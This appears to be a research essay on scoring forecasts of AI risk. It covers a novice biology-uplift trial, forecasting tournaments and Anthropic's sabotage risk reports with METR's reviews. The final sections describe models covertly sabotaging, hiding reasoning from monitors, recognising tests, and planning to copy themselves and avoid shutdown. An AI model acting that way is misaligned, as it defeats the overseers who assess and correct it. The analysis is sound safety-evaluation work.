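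The trial provides less evidence about how much AI helps compared with the internet alone. The overall forecasts imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. The measured ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval (0.24 to 2.62) includes the forecast. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit is unlikely, but AI could have doubled the success rate or reduced it somewhat.

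AI may have helped modestly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a gap just short of statistical significance. On a DNA design task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

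The results also show that multiplying the success rates for each part can be misleading. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives success rates for each core task. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the other group. Both figures are far below the actual rates, and they wrongly put the AI group ahead. People who could do one task were probably more likely to manage the others too.

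Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, although with only 17 virologists the difference could be due to chance. Virologists may underestimate how hard their routine work is for a beginner.

Novices do much better with AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on written and computational biology problems. On three of four tests, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. A developer that relied on such tests alone would have expected AI to help novices much more in the laboratory than it did.

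Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. In a discussion of the forum post **LLMs didn't help novices build viruses**, one participant wanted a similar trial with researchers with two to five years of postdoctoral experience. They already have the practical skills that the beginners lacked, so the model would only need to supply knowledge.

### How the forecasters revised the risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

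A small revision makes sense because the definition covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and an attacker might be an expert. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the models of 2028.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. Anyone who repeats the trial can check these predictions.

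The forecasts of outbreak risk were also closer together in the second survey. That isn't evidence that they were more accurate, because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results.

### Opposite errors in the same chain

The three predictions form a chain from a test score to the outcome people fear.

| Step | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A model matches a top team of virologists on a written test | After 2030 | April 2025 |
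| Beginners with AI complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| People cause a major outbreak in 2028 | 0.3%, later 0.2% | Not yet known |

Forecasters underestimated the chance that models would reach a given score and overestimated the chance that those models would then give beginners substantial help. Such opposite errors can cancel out, making the combined forecast right even though both parts are wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a model reaches the score by next year, and a 50% chance that it then gives beginners substantial help. The combined chance is 10%. If the right figures were 100% and 10%, the combined chance would also be 10%.

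The errors stop cancelling once a model has reached the score. The same forecaster would then put the chance of substantial help at 50%, which is five times too high. Scoring only one of the steps would also mislead. A reviewer who looked only at the test scores would conclude that experts worried too little about biological risk, and one who looked only at the trial would conclude the opposite.

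### Forecasts of AI progress in general

Forecasts of AI's performance on tests have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the results most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

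Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible.

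*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and superforecasters. The panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened 14 years before the deadline, so the forecast looks more accurate than it was. Participants in an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also underestimated AI progress, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

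The same panel has forecast the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. When a survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

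The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. Doubling every four months, a common estimate of the pace since 2024, would have given about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to the six hours Todd had predicted. The disagreement was mostly about whether the recent, faster trend would continue, and Todd says uncertainty about this trend also lowered the forecasts for other tests.

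This makes the scorecard less informative than its length suggests. If one mistaken belief about the trend lowered the forecasts for mathematics, coding and task length, the misses are closer to one error than to three. They also come from a period when progress sped up, so a forecaster who raises every estimate to correct for them could be badly wrong if progress slows.

Some people did expect AI to improve this quickly. In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, 421 people predicted AI's results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* They were also close on a test of AI research tasks and slightly too high on a test of software repairs. Their largest error was on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that SaferAI used in its risk models,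 where they expected 62% and the best score was 82%. Most of them were recruited from AI Digest's followers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every job by 2030, so they were unusually willing to predict rapid progress.

Forecasts about AI's effects outside tests have a more mixed record. AI Digest's forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. Forecasting test scores well therefore isn't enough to predict AI's effects outside tests.

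### Forecasts of capability thresholds

AI Digest's survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The answers come close to a track record for forecasts about capability thresholds.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
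| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The average Brier score for the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, and they did much better on most of the tests.

The ratings depend on a company's judgement as well as on what its models can do. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts in biology. Yet OpenAI gave GPT-5 the safeguards for a high rating as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Participants in the laboratory trial could use GPT-5 during the last two weeks, and the trial found no significant benefit from AI. A forecaster who predicted that models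 would give beginners little practical help could have been right about that and still lost points for their forecast of the rating.

In April 2025, OpenAI itself said it expected its models to cross the high threshold for biology in the near future. The rating did rise within months, but OpenAI had given no probability or deadline, and it assigned the rating itself.

### How to build a threshold track record

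A developer could turn such statements into a record by publishing four things before it starts testing each new model:

1. the probability that the model will cross each threshold;
2. the test that decides, including the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the judge;
3. the score it expects, with a range;
4. what happens to the forecast if the test changes or the developer drops the category.

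After testing, the developer would publish the score whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It should separately record whether it decided to apply stronger safeguards, because it may apply them as a precaution when a model falls just short.

Forecasts should include the expected score because models rarely cross thresholds, so a yes-or-no record can look almost perfect even when a developer keeps underestimating its models. Suppose a developer expects a model to score 60 on a test with a threshold of 70, and gives an 80% chance of a score between 50 and 70. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of crossing the threshold is 10%. If the model scores 68, the threshold forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though the model beat its expected score by eight points. If two more models with the same forecast also score at least 68, the developer should worry, because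 sound forecasts with independent errors would produce that result only about once in 280 sets of three.

A record of yes-or-no forecasts would also take a long time to build. Four models a year and three thresholds would give 12 forecasts a year, but the same advance in training may cause a model to cross several thresholds at once. If the correlation between results were 0.3, the 12 forecasts would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

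A test is useful only if its result could change people's minds. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Many of them already expected this to happen by 2027. By the end of 2025, the best AI score was above the human baseline. Results from open-ended, month-long projects would have been more informative, but they are much harder to collect.

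Companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's high threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model is likely to cause. A model could therefore cross the first and not the second. The researchers propose shared minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, but they found too little evidence to set a number for biology. Until companies use the same tests, an outsider can judge each company's forecasts but can't easily combine them into one record.

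Several groups already do parts of this. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes its panel's forecasts with dates and definitions, and collected predictions of the laboratory trial's results before they were released. OpenAI has published forecasts for new models, although the ones described earlier are about how often a model misbehaves rather than what it can do.

The AI Futures Project's grading of its own predictions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, shows why the original forecast has to be exact. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace on the graph the project first published, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central path from the project's April 2025 model, the pace was 104%. The same results can therefore count as a clear miss or a near-perfect forecast, depending on the baseline.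 Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a similar problem with a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Its author thought events had proved the prediction wrong, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

AI systems could make outside forecasts much cheaper. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. An outside group could run an AI forecaster before every release and compare its forecasts with the developer's. Alexander lists conditional questions, such as how a test score would change the risk of an outbreak, among the remaining challenges.

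### Could the tests miss a sudden jump?

A forecasting track record built during steady progress may be worthless when progress isn't steady. This objection has some support, since the record for task length doubled while the expert panel was still answering questions about it, and FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in nine months.

Some jumps come from the way a test counts success. If a task has ten independent steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it finishes the whole task 11% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 95% raises the completion rate to 60%. A developer that scores only finished tasks would see a sudden jump that it could have anticipated by scoring each step. This is a good reason to publish results for the steps as well, as Hong and colleagues did.

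A new training method could still produce an improvement that earlier results gave no sign of. The forecast would then fail, but the developer could catch the improvement by testing the finished model before release. Anterola and colleagues suggest doing this for automated AI research by measuring the rate of progress, establishing the usual trend, and seeing whether the new model breaks it. A break would give the developer a reason to delay the release, even though the check wouldn't have predicted it.

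The more serious danger is a sudden increase in something the tests don't measure. Once models score close to the maximum on a written virology test, they could give beginners more practical help without any change in the score. Only another laboratory trial would reveal this. The first trial began in June 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, companies had released newer models. A developer that wants to release a model within weeks has to rely on faster tests, and the trial showed how poorly those can predict what people achieve in a laboratory.

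## Does a good forecasting record earn trust on catastrophic risk?

A good record on questions that have been settled is weak evidence that someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is right. In a tournament that asked the same people about the next few years and the rest of the century, forecasters who were more accurate on the short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as the others. A bad record is more informative than a good one, and any record counts for more when the forecaster used the same reasoning for the scored forecasts and the catastrophe estimate.

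### The argument from track record

People rely on such records because they have little else to go on. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a policy analysis, needed estimates of future biological catastrophes. It took forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as its "gold standard", while granting that they might be wrong. The reasoning behind such a choice has four steps:

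1. The forecaster was accurate on questions that we can check.
2. The accuracy came from skill or a good model of the world, and not from luck or easy questions.
3. The same skill or model produced the forecast that we can't check.
4. That forecast therefore deserves more weight than one from somebody without such a record.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives two reasons to doubt that a good forecasting record earns trust on catastrophic risk. Superforecasters are roughly the most accurate 1.5% of a group of volunteers, so the label describes their results, not how they got them. Tournament questions also have precise wording and clear answers, which most real decisions lack.

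The time span is another problem. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years. They cite one study in which experts beat simple extrapolation from past rates over 25 years, but only on some types of question and with much less accuracy than over two years. Nobody has measured how skilled forecasters are over 75 years.

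### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and specialists answered up to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions, first with people of their own type and then in mixed groups. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

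By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

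| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But one mistaken belief about the pace of AI could explain all four misses. If we count the four outcomes as a single question, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

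Some of the experts' advantage on AI may also come from a general expectation of fast progress, which doesn't make forecasts more accurate in every field. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, and there they did worse. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. However, the experts who were right about AI may not be the ones who were wrong about hydrogen.

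Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change or one that continues the current trend. Both rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Being accurate on these questions therefore took less skill than it seems, which weakens the second step of the argument.

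### What a missing correlation can show

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on short-range forecasts with their beliefs about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.15 in either direction. This rules out a strong link between the measured scores and beliefs about risk, but the link with real skill could be stronger, because a score based on 38 questions is partly luck. If lasting skill explained only a quarter of the variation in scores, the measured correlation would be half the true one (the square root of a quarter), so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15 and could easily be missed. The participants were also much better forecasters than the public, and a link is harder to see among people of similar ability.

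Given the null result, nobody can use this set of scores to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that accurate forecasters worry more, or less, and not whether their level of worry is justified.

Some evidence suggests that people forecast differently when their forecasts won't be scored. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants most concerned about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. If so, forecasters may not apply the habits behind a good short-range record to their long-range forecasts.

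Another, more innocent explanation for the pattern is that someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024.

### Looking for questions that divide the sides

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

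Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the public and political response to GPT-4 as the reason.

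The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for near-term questions that might explain the disagreement. They turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the value of discrimination, which measures how much closer two people should expect their estimates of catastrophe to be once they know the answer.

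The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid shutdown in the wild. Here is the calculation for one typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
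| If the group finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The study combines these into 22.2%, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The answer should therefore narrow the gap by about one point, or roughly 5%. (The paper gives the new gap as 21.5 points, which seems to come from a logarithmic version of the measure.) The gap narrows only if METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If the abilities do appear, it widens.

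Some of this was unavoidable because, as with the biosecurity forecasts, the numbers have to be consistent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The two sides also agreed about much of what comes first. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed on what would follow, and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can't test most of this disagreement.

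### Have any of the questions been settled?

The table shows each group's median forecasts for five of the questions. At the start, the groups' median estimates of the risk were 0.1% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
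| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities above | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | 0.20% | 26% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |

The mathematics question has effectively been settled, because its list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026. Neither group expected this, but it hardly affects their views on catastrophe. The sceptics had said they would put the risk at 0.12% if it happened. The concerned group had said 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't.

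The sceptics' median forecast did better than the concerned group's, with a Brier score of 0.64 against 0.81 (lower is better). But on the four AI results from the earlier tournament, superforecasters did worse than experts. Someone who trusts whichever side has the better record on AI could therefore pick either side, depending on which questions they count.

The question about the three abilities is still open. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them highly robust.

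Whether AI can outdo superforecasters is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had matched them on ForecastBench, its continuing test of human and AI forecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professionals still outperformed individual AI systems in FutureEval, a series of live tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus.

Most of the other questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust one side about 2100 if it is mostly right about them. Readers of the institute's online summary disagreed about how much the superforecasters' records should count now. One participant pointed out that the superforecasters had earned those records on political questions lasting months, and that several concerned participants had equal or better ones. The organisers had also picked the sceptics for their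 scepticism, so it isn't surprising that they stayed sceptical. Another reader replied that superforecasters in the original tournament had not been chosen for scepticism, and that discussion hadn't persuaded them either.

### Records on unlikely events

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and the true chance is 3%. The probability that at most one of them happens is

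0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 19%

A forecaster who understates every risk threefold will still have a perfect or nearly perfect record, with at most one event, about one time in five. A forecaster whose 1% estimates are correct will have such a record 74% of the time. Such a record therefore favours the better forecaster by less than four to one, and by even less if the events share a cause.

It takes about 600 questions to reliably distinguish a true rate of 1% from a true rate of 3%. With that many questions, eleven or more events would occur about 4% of the time if the rate is 1%, and 97% of the time if it is 3%. If both rates were ten times lower, it would take about ten times as many questions.

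| Stated chance | True chance | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 6,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | about 6 million |

Such errors are also hard to see in the Brier score. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 3% worsens the score by an average of 0.0004 per question, or a total of 0.04 over a hundred questions, which is less than a forecaster can gain or lose on one ordinary question.

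The 0.12% and 20% estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are so far apart that a few independent cases would be enough to test them. If we could observe 14 independent worlds and none had a catastrophe, that would cast doubt on the 20% estimate, because a result like that would have only a 4% chance if the estimate were right. But we can observe only one world, so forecasters have to be judged on other questions, and the argument again depends on how similar those questions are to the one about AI catastrophe.

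### How a record can look better than it is

Answering easy questions is the simplest way to inflate a forecasting record, so comparing a forecaster with a simple rule is more useful than the score alone. Short deadlines can also inflate a record. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in doubting AI forecasters, but the same caution applies to human records.

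On some ForecastBench questions, a forecaster can also score well by copying the prediction market price supplied with the question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number tested. The correction is necessary because, among 500 forecasters exactly as good as the market, about 25 would seem to beat it by chance at the usual one-in-twenty standard. If only those 25 advertised their results, they would all look skilled.

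Selective publication can also make a single forecaster's record look better than it is. A company might make 40 predictions, see 20 come true, and publish 15 of the successes and five of the failures. Its success rate would then appear to be 75% instead of 50%. Outsiders can prevent this only if the company registers the full list in advance. Tests on past events can mislead because an AI system may have seen the answers in its training data or in a search. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives this as its reason for doubting several claims that AI has matched superforecasters.

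Rewards can distort forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but they can improve their chance of coming first by exaggerating. Suppose eleven people all believe an event is 70% likely, and ten of them say so. If the eleventh claims 100%, their expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but they have a 70% chance of winning outright.

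Forecasters have an incentive to give low estimates of catastrophic risk, because the lowest estimate gets the best score in every year without a catastrophe, and a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to correct the record.

### When a record should count

It is easier to show from a track record that a forecaster is bad than that one is good. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of ten independent events and three of them happen, either the forecaster was badly wrong or something with about a 1 in 9,000 chance happened. If none of them happens, we learn much less, because that would happen 35% of the time even if the true chance of each were 10%. The same is true of risk models. A few clear failures are enough to reject one, but its developer has to score the model to find them.

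A good record deserves more weight when the scored and unscored forecasts depend on the same mechanism. Suppose we start with equal trust in two forecasters, one who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and one who puts it at 0.12%. The first then earns a record that is ten times as likely if they understand AI better than the second as it is if the second understands it better. How far this should move us toward the 20% estimate depends on how likely it is that the same understanding produced that estimate.

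| Chance that the record bears on the catastrophe estimate | Trust in the first forecaster | Combined risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 54% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 14.1% |
| 100% | 91% | 18.2% |

Success at forecasting elections might belong near the top of this table. A developer's model of how attackers use AI could belong further down if it correctly predicts how many users will get past the safeguards next month and how quickly staff will catch them. The developer also uses these numbers to estimate the risk from misuse. But a good record on these predictions supports only the parts of the estimate that they test, which don't include the chance that a successful attacker will cause a catastrophe.

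Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend choosing questions about early signs that are each closely related to the long-term outcome but not to one another, so that each adds new information. However, two signs that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other, whereas at 0.7 they can be uncorrelated. The most relevant questions will therefore tend to overlap.

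Reciprocal scoring is a proposed way to score forecasts quickly when the outcome is decades away. Two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median forecast and get their scores within days. This rewards careful thought when the teams can't coordinate and expect each other to aim for the truth. But if both teams share the same mistaken belief, both will score well, so the method can't show which side is right about AI.

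Their strongest argument for keeping records is that forecasting skill could help people notice a growing danger in time to act, even if it extends only one to five years ahead rather than to 2100. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about roughly that period, and forecasters can build a relevant record within it.

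## How have developers' risk reports used sub-claims, and how did they fare?

Anthropic has published the most detailed sets of sub-claims about its own models. Outside reviewers agreed with its overall conclusion in 2025 and early 2026 but doubted several of the sub-claims. Incidents later in 2026 supported some of those doubts. The reports are hard to score more exactly because Anthropic gave numbers for few of the sub-claims and mostly described risk in words such as "very low".

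### The 2025 pilot report

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model's own misaligned actions, rather than people's misuse of it, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report's top-level claim was that this risk was very low but not completely negligible. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The analysis covered nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research or corrupting its successors' training data.

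Three claims about the model supported the conclusion.

| Claim about Claude Opus 4 | Main evidence | Could a later observation contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work | Clear errors in tests and everyday use, and similar weaknesses in earlier models | Yes, if someone got it to do such tasks reliably |
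| On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Poor results in three tests of covert sabotage | Only in part, because "complex" has no exact meaning |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across conversations | An audit with more than a dozen methods and hundreds of hours of human testing | Hardly, because the claim allows for clearly misaligned actions in rare situations |

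The claims depend on one another. The audit is good evidence about the model's goals only if the second claim is true and the model couldn't hide those goals from the auditors. The second claim depends partly on the first, since an unreliable model would eventually reveal its goals. If Anthropic had underestimated the model's abilities, all three claims would have been weaker.

Anthropic said it gave no probability for the top-level claim because the pathways were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one. The reason is fair, but without a number, "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million.

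### METR's first review

METR, which measures AI time horizons, reviewed the pilot report before publication. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low, agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that a model could potentially act on a simple misaligned goal without writing anything down, so a lack of suspicious reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR also thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out evaluation awareness.

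METR suggested restating the second claim as a limit on the length of task that the model could complete while hiding its reasoning. It also recommended "more proactive predictions about model performance", which would show when performance was unexpected.

The review's clearest result came from a factual question. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not discouraged the model from writing down misaligned reasoning. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic could check this sub-claim against its own records because it was about something that had already happened. METR had less opportunity to check the answers itself, and had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

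### The claims about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same conclusion with four claims:

1. Anthropic's standard training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals.
2. The alignment assessment, a large set of tests and investigations, found no evidence of such goals in this model.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
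4. The model's limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

The argument from inability had become weaker with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic admitted that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". The model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, and it scored so highly on most automated tests of AI research that they no longer helped to rule out dangerous ability. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast, well past the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey instead, in which none of the 16 participants believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

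Anthropic also listed observations that would cast doubt on its assumptions, mainly to decide whether the argument would still apply to later models. The table shows some of these observations.

| Assumption | Observation that would undermine it | Is the test clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards outside the model are effective | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of completing a harmful side task unnoticed | Yes |
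| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning, or an equivalent jump in earlier training | Yes, but outsiders lack the data |
| Many people can see how the model behaves | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility in a setting where a pathway applies | Partly, because "meaningful" needs judgement |
| The audit can find dangerous goals | An audited model unexpectedly attempts an egregiously misaligned action that could substantially raise the risk from a pathway | No, because several terms need judgement |
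| Anthropic knows of no dangerous goals that would add substantially to the risk | A new audit reports major concerning findings | No |

Opus 4.6 scored 18% on SHADE-Arena when a monitor could read its reasoning. If a pathway requires three hidden actions and the model has an independent 18% chance of succeeding at each, it completes all three 0.6% of the time (0.18³). With a 60% chance at each, it would complete all three 22% of the time. Because the chance of success falls with each added action, Anthropic was less worried about pathways that require many difficult actions, though this was only part of its reasoning. The calculation is less reassuring for a pathway that needs only one action, and Anthropic didn't regard the test as strong evidence.

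These observations are useful warning signs, but they aren't sub-predictions, because Anthropic gave no probabilities or dates for them. Two forecasters could both accept the list even if one thought a model had a 5% chance of passing 60% within a year and the other thought it had a 90% chance. If a new model did pass 60%, that would show only that the argument no longer covered that model, not that Anthropic had been wrong about Opus 4.6.

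### METR's second review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. The reviewers found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of the four claims.

| Claim | METR's view | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | Such goals could come from stages of training that Anthropic's argument largely left out |
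| The assessment found no evidence of them | Agreed | Anthropic didn't say what rate of misbehaviour would count as evidence |
| The model couldn't have hidden them | Uncertain | The model may recognise artificial tests |
| The model's abilities are too limited for ambitious harm | Agreed | Few tests made a strong effort to bring those abilities out |

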